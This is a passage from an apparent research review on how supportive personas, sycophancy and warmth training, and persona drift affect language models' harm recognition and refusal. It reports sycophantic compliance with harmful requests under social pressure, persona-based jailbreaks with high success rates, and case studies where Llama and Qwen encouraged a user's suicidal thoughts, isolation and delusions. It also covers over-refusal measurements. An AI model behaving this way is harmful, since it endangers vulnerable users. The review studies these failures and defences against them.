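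| Both | −21.9 | +3.5 |

Resetting the features that rose under pressure had almost no effect, so they look more like signs of the pressure than causes of the answer. The features that fell mattered more, and many of them normally respond to humanities content. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the result as suppression of ordinary reasoning.

That description seems a little too strong. The table shows changes in probability, not in how many questions the model got wrong. Restoring the fallen features barely raised the probability of the correct answer, and most of the probability went to the other two wrong answers. The fallen features apparently help the model resist a suggestion, but restoring them doesn't restore its ability to choose the correct answer. A few of the features the researchers labelled also respond to particular answer letters, which makes it harder to say what had been lost.

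A probe trained on several forms of pressure at once could identify successful pressure by layer 8, before the wrong answer became dominant at around layer 17.

The task is factual and involves no harmful request, so this is only an analogy for harm recognition. If a supportive persona works the same way, researchers looking for a sycophancy feature that switches on may find one that makes no difference. They would learn more from checking which features have become less active.

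### Directions that induce sycophancy without sustaining it

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy by running a Gemma-2 model through 948 situations in which someone puts social pressure on it, each with four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others described a character who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to win approval, and one who gives way to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier given only the text identified which prompt was used 57.8% of the time. Probes on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onwards.

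A probe could separate the three kinds of agreement just by detecting which system prompt the model had read. To check for this, the researchers removed the personas and used only the situations to elicit each kind. Probes trained on these runs still separated the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18.

They then computed a small set of directions for each kind of sycophancy, and tried adding them to neutral runs and removing them from sycophantic ones. Adding eight directions reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for flattery and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. To score the removals, they measured how far the model's predictions for the next word moved:

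$$\text{necessity} = \frac{K_{\text{removed}} - K_{\text{random}}}{K_{\text{zeroed}} - K_{\text{random}}}.$$

$K$ is the size of the movement after removing the sycophancy directions, removing random directions, or setting the whole activation to zero. If these three values of $K$ are 0.5, 0.1 and 8.1, necessity is $(0.5 - 0.1)/(8.1 - 0.1) = 0.05$. Measured necessity was always below 0.07, so Jain and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy directions can induce sycophancy but aren't needed to sustain it.

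The effect may be larger than it looks on this scale, which compares it with setting the activation to zero. Zeroing an activation normally ruins the output, so even a few per cent of that effect could be a noticeable change in behaviour. The researchers also removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last prompt token, so later layers could still draw on the persona in the system prompt through attention.

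Even so, the result fits what Bosco and Srinivasan found when they suppressed the persona direction under written role-play. It's another reason not to assume that steering a model towards warmth affects its harm signal in the same way as a warm system prompt.

### What is known about supportive personas

There appears to be no published experiment that measures a model's internal harm or risk signals while it follows a supportive persona prompt, although one may well exist. Several studies have come close. For example, Jain and colleagues used prompts that would suit such an experiment, presenting the same situations under a warm and a neutral persona, but they measured sycophancy rather than harm.

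In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five sycophantic roles, including an enabler, a cheerleader and a people-pleaser, and five candid ones, such as a skeptic and a tough-love mentor. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction separated the two groups cleanly, with the default Assistant near the candid group, so an enabler persona measurably shifts the model's activations away from their default. Their probes were for sycophancy and deception, so they don't show whether a model playing an enabler still represents a user's plan as dangerous.

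Behavioural studies suggest that companion apps have trouble both recognizing that a user is at risk and responding safely. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that companion apps fully recognized a simulated user's crisis 49.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% for general-purpose chatbots. Harmful replies were common even when the app had recognized the crisis. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* found that 22.2% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies to disclosures of risk were harmful. But companion apps may run on weaker models than general-purpose chatbots, so the gap in recognition can't be attributed to their personas.

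Gilg and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect what the model writes. Researchers could also use directions like these to check whether a supportive prompt raises warmth and lowers something like alarm when a user describes a dangerous plan. A drop in alarm alone wouldn't show that the model had missed the danger, because a calm tone is part of the role.

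### An experiment that would measure the risk signal

The main comparison needs requests where supporting the user would itself be dangerous. One user might ask for encouragement to keep drinking every night to hold off flashbacks, while a matched user asks for encouragement to keep walking every night for the same reason. Other pairs could cover stopping medication, extreme dieting or going back to a violent partner. Some conventional requests about fraud or hacking could be included for comparison.

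Each pair would run under several system prompts of equal length. Warmth and agreement usually come together in supportive personas, so the experiment should vary them separately by using four characters: warm and validating, warm but candid, cool but validating, and cool and candid. It also needs a neutral instruction as a control and several wordings of each character.

Researchers would first build and check a harmfulness direction on such pairs without a persona, then measure each request's score along that direction under each persona, at the request's last token. They would compare the gap between the two scores in each pair with and without the persona. Suppose the harmful request scores 6 and its harmless twin scores 1 without a persona. If they score 4 and −1 under the supportive persona, both scores have dropped by 2 but the gap is still 5. If they score 2 and 1, the gap has shrunk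 to 1.

A smaller gap still wouldn't prove that recognition had failed, as Lampinen and colleagues' results show. The next step would be to train a new probe on conversations that already contain the supportive prompt and test it on kinds of harm absent from its training data, so that it couldn't rely on words from that data. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the model still represents the harm, but in a form the old probe can't detect. If both fail, lost recognition becomes much more likely.

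The same runs should include a refusal reading at the answer-start tokens and a preference reading like the one Gilg and colleagues used. If the harm reading holds steady while preference for the validating reply rises, that would favour the explanation that the model now values the replies differently. If the harm and preference readings both hold steady while the refusal reading drops, a weaker link between recognising harm and refusing is the better explanation. People or an automated judge would also have to read the replies to catch soft refusals.

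To test causation, researchers could copy activations from the neutral run into the supportive run while leaving the persona in the prompt. If copying them at the request tokens restores safe replies, the persona had changed how the model processed the request. If that fails and copying at the answer-start tokens works, the persona's effect arises later. The copying should cover many features at once, because restoring a single feature rarely brought refusal back in Swain and Dutta's tests. The model should still be willing to encourage the walks afterward.

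The experiment's success will probably depend on which requests it uses. On standard harmful requests, Li and colleagues' warm persona prompt raised harmful compliance by at most about seven percentage points. At that rate, 400 requests would give only about 30 cases in which the persona turned a safe reply into a harmful one.

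## Training experiments: sycophancy, warmth and refusal

If sycophancy makes a model help with harmful requests, then training the model to be less sycophantic should make it refuse more often. Training also avoids a problem with persona prompts, which add an instruction that could itself lower refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They reduced sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points in a 35-billion-parameter model, but its refusal of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. Sycophancy mattered more when the same requests came with social pressure.

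### Choosing a sycophancy feature

The experiments used three Qwen3.5 base models, named 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B for their size in billions of parameters. Base models haven't had the post-training that creates the Assistant persona, but these three already refused 42% to 89% of harmful requests.

Each model wrote two answers to 1,400 requests, one under an instruction to be sycophantic and one under an instruction to be independent. The requests covered seven situations in which agreement conflicts with good judgement, including bad plans, false premises and distressed users who make unsupported accusations. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer:

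$$\bar\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_j(\text{sycophantic}_i) - s_j(\text{independent}_i)\big], \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \bar\Delta_j.$$

The score $s_j$ is the average of feature $j$'s five strongest activations in the first 128 tokens of an answer, and $N$ is 1,400. Steering confirmed that the chosen feature affects behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it made 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent.

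One of the seven situations involved harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer is to comply, so the feature may partly represent harmful compliance. The same category also supplies 57 of the 400 prompts in the later sycophancy test. This overlap should make sycophancy and harmful compliance rise and fall together, which makes it more surprising that they mostly didn't.

### Adding the trait in training leaves less of it behind

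Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In some runs they also added the sycophancy direction to the model's activations wherever it was predicting a word of the reply. They did not add it during testing. They call this method compensatory feature injection and adapted it from a technique in research on persona vectors.

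Steering with the feature makes a model more sycophantic, but models trained with it turn out less sycophantic once it is gone. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let $u$ be the amount of sycophancy that the weights supply, $u_0$ the amount they supplied before training, $T$ the amount that the training replies call for, and $\beta$ the amount the researchers add. Training then roughly minimizes

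$$w\,(T - \beta - u)^2 + \rho\,(u_0 - u)^2,$$

where $w$ is the pressure to match the replies and $\rho$ is the weights' resistance to change. The minimum is at

$$u^* = \frac{\rho\,u_0 + w\,(T - \beta)}{\rho + w}.$$

With $u_0 = 0$, $T = 10$, $w = 4$ and $\rho = 1$, ordinary training gives $u^* = 8$. When $\beta = 5$, the weights learn only 4 because the injection supplies most of the rest, and they stay at 4 after the researchers remove it. When $\beta = -5$, the weights must also offset the injection, so they reach 12.

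At modest injection strengths, the effects went in the predicted direction. The 35B model gave sycophantic replies to 345 of the 400 test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 131 with $\beta = 5$. Negative injection made all three models more sycophantic.

To check whether the chosen feature mattered, the researchers repeated the training with three random features per model. They measured the gap between sycophancy rates after negative and positive injection, averaged over strengths of 1, 2 and 5. For the chosen feature, the gap was 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B and 41.0 in the 35B. The nine random features gave gaps between −14.5 and 15.0. But at higher strengths, random features reduced sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen one did, so a large reduction alone doesn't show that the feature was responsible.

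### Direct refusal barely follows

The researchers then gave the models 296 clearly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard test set, with no pressure added. In the 2B model, positive injection lowered sycophancy by 43.0 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also lowered refusal by 7.1 points. In the 9B model, refusal declined slightly despite a large drop in sycophancy. Refusal rose only in the 35B model, by 1.7 points, or five more refusals out of 296.

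Making the models more sycophantic didn't reliably weaken direct refusal either. With negative injection, refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B and fell modestly in the 2B. Random features could match or exceed the chosen feature's gains in refusal, so the small rise in the 35B model may be unrelated to sycophancy.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that eagerness to please explains most harmful compliance with plain requests. But a plain request gives the model little information about what would please the user, so it may be a poor test for the effect.

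### The same requests under social pressure

For the second test, Wang and colleagues added a short text after each request. It appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. They kept the wording for each request the same across all versions of a model. The table shows how many of the 296 requests each version refused, as a percentage:

| Model | Training | Direct | Under pressure |
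|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None added | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Sycophantic replies | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Same, with injection | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None added | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Sycophantic replies | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Same, with injection | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | None added | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Sycophantic replies | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Same, with injection | 85.8% | 90.5% |

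All three original models refused more requests with the added pressure text than without it, perhaps because urging a model not to refuse makes a request look suspicious. Sycophancy training lowered refusal under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B. In the 9B and 35B models, the drop was about three times as large as on direct requests, so testing only direct requests would have missed most of it.

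Injection recovered about 57% of the loss in the 9B model and 95% in the 35B model. The 9B result is the clearest sign of an effect specific to pressure, because refusal under pressure rose by 14.5 points while direct refusal fell slightly. In the 2B model, direct refusal rose by 33.8 points and refusal under pressure by 17.6, so the model mostly became more likely to refuse in general.

The pressure test used stronger injections than the direct test: 10 instead of 5 in the 2B model, 80 instead of 40 in the 9B, and 30 instead of 5 in the 35B. Doubling the strength in the 2B model turned the earlier 7.1-point fall in direct refusal into a 33.8-point rise. All the training runs used the same random seed, so it's hard to know how much of this swing would recur if they were repeated.

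A paired comparison helps separate resistance to pressure from a general change in refusal by covering only the requests that both trained versions of a model refused when asked directly. The 35B model had 235 of these. Under pressure, the version trained without injection gave harmful help on 54 of them where the injected version didn't, and the reverse never happened. The corresponding counts were 29 and 2 out of 221 for the 9B model, and 16 and 1 out of 119 for the 2B model. The injected versions kept more of their refusals under pressure, even for the 2B model.

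It is less clear that they did so because they were less sycophantic. Wang and colleagues call the revised positive settings exploratory and report no random-direction control under pressure. Random features matched the gains in direct refusal, so they might also match the gains under pressure. The pressure texts also combine emotional appeals with an instruction to comply, and the researchers did not compare them with neutral text of similar length. They also did not train a version on independent answers to the same prompts, which would show how much any fine-tuning of this kind reduces refusal.

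### What the order of the prompt implies about recognition

Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the models recognized harm, and they say "knowing but pleasing" remains a hypothesis until someone does. Their automated judge recorded whether a harmful reply acknowledged the harm, but they don't treat that label as evidence of what the model represented internally.

The pressure text came after the request, so each model's activations at the request tokens are the same with and without it. When a model refuses a request without the pressure text but helps with it, the cause must therefore lie in how the model processes the later tokens, not in a failure to register the harm while reading the request.

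Several explanations remain. The pressure text might lead the model to treat the user as trustworthy and interpret the request charitably. The model might give more weight to the user's approval, or the harm signal might have less influence on the answer-start tokens. The argument also covers only the effect of pressure. Sycophancy training changed the weights, so weaker harm recognition could still explain why the larger models refused fewer direct requests after training.

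### Training models to be warm

Warmth is closer to what companion app developers intend than flattery is. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models: Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. For training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

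On plain questions, the warm models made an average of 7.4 percentage points more errors than the original models. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as a belief, and 12.1 points when the user did so while expressing an emotion. The warm models are therefore especially likely to agree with distressed users who hold mistaken beliefs, even though these users may most need correcting.

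The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reported that when users expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models nearly doubled, from a baseline of 6.8 points to 11.9. The published version uses a baseline of 7.4, which makes the increase 60%. It also adds GPT-4o to a control in which the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained models on them. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't alone cause the errors.

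*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that a shift in the training data may still explain part of the decline. It calls for a baseline trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. The cold control is close to this baseline, but cold rewriting may itself improve accuracy by making answers more direct. If so, the difference between warm and cold models overstates the harm from warmth.

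Warm and original models refused harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training selectively affects accuracy without weakening safety mechanisms in general. But they included refusals in the training data, as one of six equally sampled types of conversation, to avoid teaching the models not to refuse. The models were therefore trained on many warm refusals, which a dataset of only affectionate chat wouldn't contain.

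AdvBench also tests only whether a model refuses direct requests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the larger models' refusal fell about three times as much under pressure as on direct requests, so a warm model could pass AdvBench and still comply when a distressed user pleads for help with something dangerous. Testing this would require adding the sadness statements to harmful requests, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with factual questions.

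*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training weakened safety. Training that combined warmth with a low-agreeableness persona improved safety, even though the models' replies became warmer. If that result holds up, the loss of safety comes from the deference that usually accompanies warmth, not from a kind tone.

The same work suggests that the warmth direction points partly towards compliance and so pushes the model past its threshold for helping. However, both kinds of training reduced the cosine similarity between the warmth and compliance directions in all four models, so this reduction alone can't explain why one kind weakened safety and the other improved it.

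### Safety from personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tried to make models safer through personality alone. They trained the models on 66 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I insult people" and "I shirk my duties", each paired with a reply that disagrees. None of the statements mentions a harmful request.

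They used latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep giving the right answer while something disturbs its activations. Each round has two steps. The first searches for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the model most likely to agree with the bad trait, and the second updates the weights $\theta$ so that the model disagrees anyway:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le 6} L_\theta(\text{agree} \mid x, \delta), \qquad \text{then adjust } \theta \text{ to lower } L_\theta(\text{disagree} \mid x, \delta^*).$$

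Here $x$ is the statement and $L$ is the model's error in predicting the given reply. The disturbance acts on the input embeddings and on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

After 30 rounds of training, attack success against Qwen3-8B was close to zero, both for direct HarmBench requests and for five kinds of jailbreak, and the model lost almost nothing on standard ability tests. Mistral-7B, which started with weaker safety training, complied with 79% of direct harmful requests before the training and 33% after 8 rounds.

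Part of the gain came from greater reluctance to answer. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming rose from 53% to 66%. A conventional version of the method, trained on thousands of harmful requests, reached 99%, so personality training caused much less over-refusal. But it didn't make Qwen better at telling these prompts from harmful ones, whereas *HARC* seems to have improved that ability on XSTest.

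The control experiments make it doubtful that good character produced the refusals. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models with the answers shuffled, and with the answers reversed so that the model endorsed bad traits and rejected good ones. Both versions eventually reached low attack success rates too, though their general ability suffered badly. If the traits caused refusal, teaching the opposite traits should have made the model more compliant. A damaged model may be unable to give usable harmful help, so these controls don't rule out an effect of the traits, but they do show that a low attack success rate isn't evidence of a safer personality.

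Another possibility is that training a model to disagree strengthens its general tendency to say no, much as adding the refusal direction did in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the disagreement direction their training produces with a refusal direction, but haven't yet done so. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because training on agreement with positive statements also reduced attack success, though it reduced the model's ability more than training on disagreement did.

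Merzouk and colleagues' choice of traits also conflicts with the low-agreeableness result. Their items reward agreeableness, and even teach the model to deny that it contradicts people. Both approaches reportedly improved safety, although one raised agreeableness and the other lowered it. Agreeableness covers both concern for others and reluctance to disagree, which could easily have opposite effects on harmful compliance.

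### A safe role in the weights

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, trained models to play a kind, honest and principled character. A larger model wrote the character's description, answered personality and values questionnaires in that role, and turned the questions into everyday scenarios, such as meeting new neighbours. The training data also included 240 refusals of jailbreak prompts, written in the character's voice. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on ordinary conversations and standard refusals of the same 240 prompts.

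In base models, role training mostly did better than ordinary refusal training. In Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 8.7% after role training, compared with 15.3% after ordinary refusal training, and the role-trained model fully answered 54% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 30%. When an attacker forced the reply to open with words of agreement, the gap in attack success was larger, at 16.5% compared with 42.6%. Ordinary refusal training may mainly teach the opening words of a refusal, whereas the character's refusals give reasons that can influence the rest of the reply.

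Role training had mixed benefits in chat models. With a forced opening, it raised attack success in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 22.5% to 28.6%, while ordinary refusal training lowered it to 17.2%. Chat models already have an Assistant persona, and a new safe character may add little to it or even interfere with it.

It's also difficult to separate the effect of the character from that of the refusals, because every version of the role data contained the same 240 refusals. In LRC-4B, a small model distilled from a chat model, adding the everyday scenarios raised attack success from 2.6% to 18.8%. The scenarios made refusals a smaller part of the training data, so the refusals probably accounted for much of the model's resistance to standard attacks. But the scenarios also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model fully answered, from 25.6% to 48.8%.

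### A trained trait and an instruction

Pang and colleagues also gave LRC-4B the character description as a system prompt, without any training. These are the average attack success rates:

| Version of LRC-4B | Standard tests | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Safe role as a prompt | 33.0% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 22.2% | 12.7% |
| Safe role trained in | 18.8% | 5.0% |

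Pang and colleagues conclude that training the role into a model works better than putting it in the prompt. The trained version is clearly the safest, but it was also trained on 240 refusals, and the prompted version was not. A fairer comparison is with ordinary refusal training, over which the trained role lowered attack success by 3.4 points on standard tests and 7.7 with a forced opening. The prompt lowered attack success by 4.2 and 8.0 points compared with the original model. These reductions are similar in absolute terms, but the trained role started from lower rates, so each point was a larger share of the remaining successful attacks.

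The warmth experiments are a closer match to persona prompting, because Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions they had used to rewrite the training replies. The prompted models also tended to make more errors, but the effects were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest increases were 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B, both when users stated incorrect beliefs. A warm system prompt can therefore increase errors substantially, but measurements on a model trained to be warm will probably overstate the effect of prompting.

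Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling a Llama model not to be sycophantic made it agree more with the assumptions in a user's question. The same instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrect and disagree more. An instruction names a trait without specifying how to act on it, whereas training examples show what to do in particular cases. But training also teaches the model whatever else the examples have in common, such as their subject matter or how often they include refusals.

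The two methods also call for different internal measurements. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so researchers can swap activations between runs with and without it, and a harmfulness direction from the same model remains a reasonable starting point. Training does change the weights, so a direction found in the original model may no longer represent harmfulness. Researchers would have to find the direction again in the trained model and test it on new requests.

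Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions, so it could well survive warmth or sycophancy training too. Wang, Ibrahim, Merzouk, Pang and their colleagues did not test this in their experiments. Wang and colleagues' models would suit such a test because the versions trained with and without injection learned from the same replies but respond very differently to pressure.

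## Persona drift over long conversations

A model can also move away from the Assistant persona over a conversation, without a persona instruction or extra training. Researchers call this persona drift. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B first told the user that its main goal was to provide assistance, but ended by encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues present this conversation as a case study in *The Assistant Axis*, where they measure how far a model has moved from its default character and try to keep it from drifting.

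### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 2 27B. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and analyst to ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model picked out the replies that played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get a vector for the role. A role that a model sometimes played fully and sometimes only partly could have two vectors, so each model had 377 to 463 vectors in total.

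The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. The first direction had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It was similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between the roles' positions in any two of them. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

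Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as

$$v = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model replies as itself and $\mu_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the fully played roles. Both averages use the same questions, which should keep differences in subject matter out of the axis.

Steering shows that the axis affects behaviour. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

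The axis seems to build on characters that models learn before post-training. Steering two base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as people in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as religious figures. This fits the selection account that Marks and colleagues proposed.

### Which messages move a model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users, who included a perfectionist graduate student seeking support late at night. They ran 100 conversations in each domain, each up to 15 turns long, and gave the models under test no system prompt.

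The models mostly stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved well away from it. Llama moved further in the philosophical conversations than in the therapy-like ones. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

The simulated users may have exaggerated the drift, because they were told their purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. But they had the same instructions in every domain, so this can't easily explain why the models drifted more in therapy conversations than in coding ones.

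Replies far from the Assistant persona tended to follow messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience is like, requested a specific literary voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability. In one disclosure, which was neither harmful nor manipulative, a user described a pottery class where their hands shook badly. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the Assistant persona.

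The researchers also converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a message about grief always puts the model at 2 on the axis and a debugging question always puts it at 8. The latest message then predicts the model's position perfectly. But a message about grief changes the position by −6 if it follows a debugging question and by 0 if it follows another message about grief, so the latest message alone predicts the change poorly.

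Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, "drift" is slightly misleading. A model may appear to drift because the user's messages become more emotional, rather than because it is gradually losing its character. These explanations are hard to separate, since each user message also responds to what the model has just written.

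Another of their conversations shows that a model can move back toward the Assistant end. Qwen started far from it, playing an information broker who helps with insider trading. It gave unethical information at first, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused half the time when the user asked about getting a fake passport.

The axis may measure topic as well as character. The researchers built it from replies to the same questions, but used it to compare conversations about very different subjects. A reply about grief contains different words from a reply about debugging, even if the same Assistant writes both. The $R^2$ values may also reflect topic, because a regression could do fairly well just by distinguishing therapy messages from coding messages.

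### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Personas designed as attacks usually defeated the three models' safety training. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without them. The test used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm.

Steering towards the Assistant end greatly reduced these rates, but mostly without producing refusals. When Llama played an eco-extremist and the user asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it normally suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reporting problems to regulators. (Steering along the axis also changes how often a model gives harmful help in other languages, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found in nine of them.)

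The next experiment tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts its later behavior. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. Position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Squared, these correlations mean that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

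Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, while those further away varied a lot. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance therefore measures how much the model's character has changed, not how bad the new character is. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that hero and villain personas moved compliance in opposite directions.

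A model might also become more compliant without moving far along the axis, since Zhong and Li's compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to it.

This experiment used explicit role prompts and only one earlier turn, so it doesn't show that a model is more likely to answer a harmful question after drifting during a long emotional conversation. The evidence for that claim is a few case studies.

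### A supportive conversation that became dangerous

At the start of the conversation with Llama, the user was growing attached to it. The model was cautious at first, but later claimed it had never interacted with anyone like this user. Its position on the Assistant Axis slowly fell. Towards the end, the user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and when they then said they wanted to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea.

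Qwen behaved similarly with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. It promised to be with the user forever, supported their plan to cut themselves off from other people, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In a third conversation, the user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen. When they mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." *AI Psychosis* (2026) found in a separate experiment that long conversations can amplify delusion-related language, and that giving the AI a running score of that language could reduce or reverse the effect.

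Lu and colleagues write that Llama failed to recognize a mental health emergency. That reasonably describes its replies, but the researchers didn't measure a harm signal inside the model. Llama may have represented the danger and still written what a devoted companion would say. Its replies could reflect lost recognition, changed valuation, a weakened link or blocked expression.

The case studies also can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose them as examples. The position fell as the replies worsened, but the user's messages were also becoming more extreme.

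### Activation capping

Steering all the time could make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler intervention called activation capping. It changes an activation $h$ only if its projection onto the axis is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

$v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation $h$ onto it. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 2. The minimum of $2 - 5$ and 0 is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ to the activation and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same.

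The name is confusing because the operation sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for limiting a projection from above, $\min(p, \tau)$, and "floor" for limiting it from below, $\max(p, \tau)$, which is what Lu and colleagues did.

They applied it at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections from a large collection of replies, most from models playing other characters and the rest from the default Assistant.

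Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reports roughly 50% in its own summary. This is a relative reduction, so with a 60% reduction, a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still give them about 32% of the time. The 60% figure may also be a little optimistic because it comes from the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds.

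The capped models maintained their performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so capping might have made the models more reluctant to answer harmless questions that sound alarming. That seems less likely than with refusal steering, since the capped models often redirected a request instead of refusing it.

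Capping may alter normal conversations quite often, although Anthropic describes it as acting only when activations leave their normal range. The threshold is approximately the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies, so a good share of those replies probably fall below it. The changes may be small and do little harm.

The researchers then reran the case studies with the same user messages and capping on. Llama still responded warmly, but it suggested the user seek connection with other people. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, Llama identified them as signs of serious distress. Qwen also stopped encouraging isolation and delusions.

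In Llama, capping begins at layer 56, so it can't change what the earlier layers compute from the same text. If capping made the model recognize the emergency in an otherwise unchanged conversation, the information it needed must already have been available at layer 56.

But the capped Llama gave more measured replies from the start, so the conversation was already different by the time the user mentioned suicide. A better test would keep the original conversation and apply capping only to the final reply. If the model then recognized the emergency, it would be hard to attribute the original failure to a lost ability to recognize it.

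### Why support can sit close to the Assistant and still lead away from it

In Llama, the vectors for "supportive" and "patient" are among the trait vectors most similar to the default Assistant. Yet therapy-like conversations, where you would expect a model to show both traits, move Llama away from the Assistant.

The word "supportive" may cover two different ways of behaving. The researchers measured traits on general questions, where being supportive means giving a kind and useful answer, much as the Assistant usually does. A counsellor is supportive in this way, and base models steered towards the Assistant end produced self-descriptions as therapists more often. But by the end of the case study, Llama was acting as a romantic companion. It may have moved from professional support to personal devotion, rather than from less warmth to more.

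This would fit Mahadik and Skapars' finding that the default Assistant is closer to candid roles than to sycophantic ones. Perhaps validation moves a model away from the Assistant more than kindness does.

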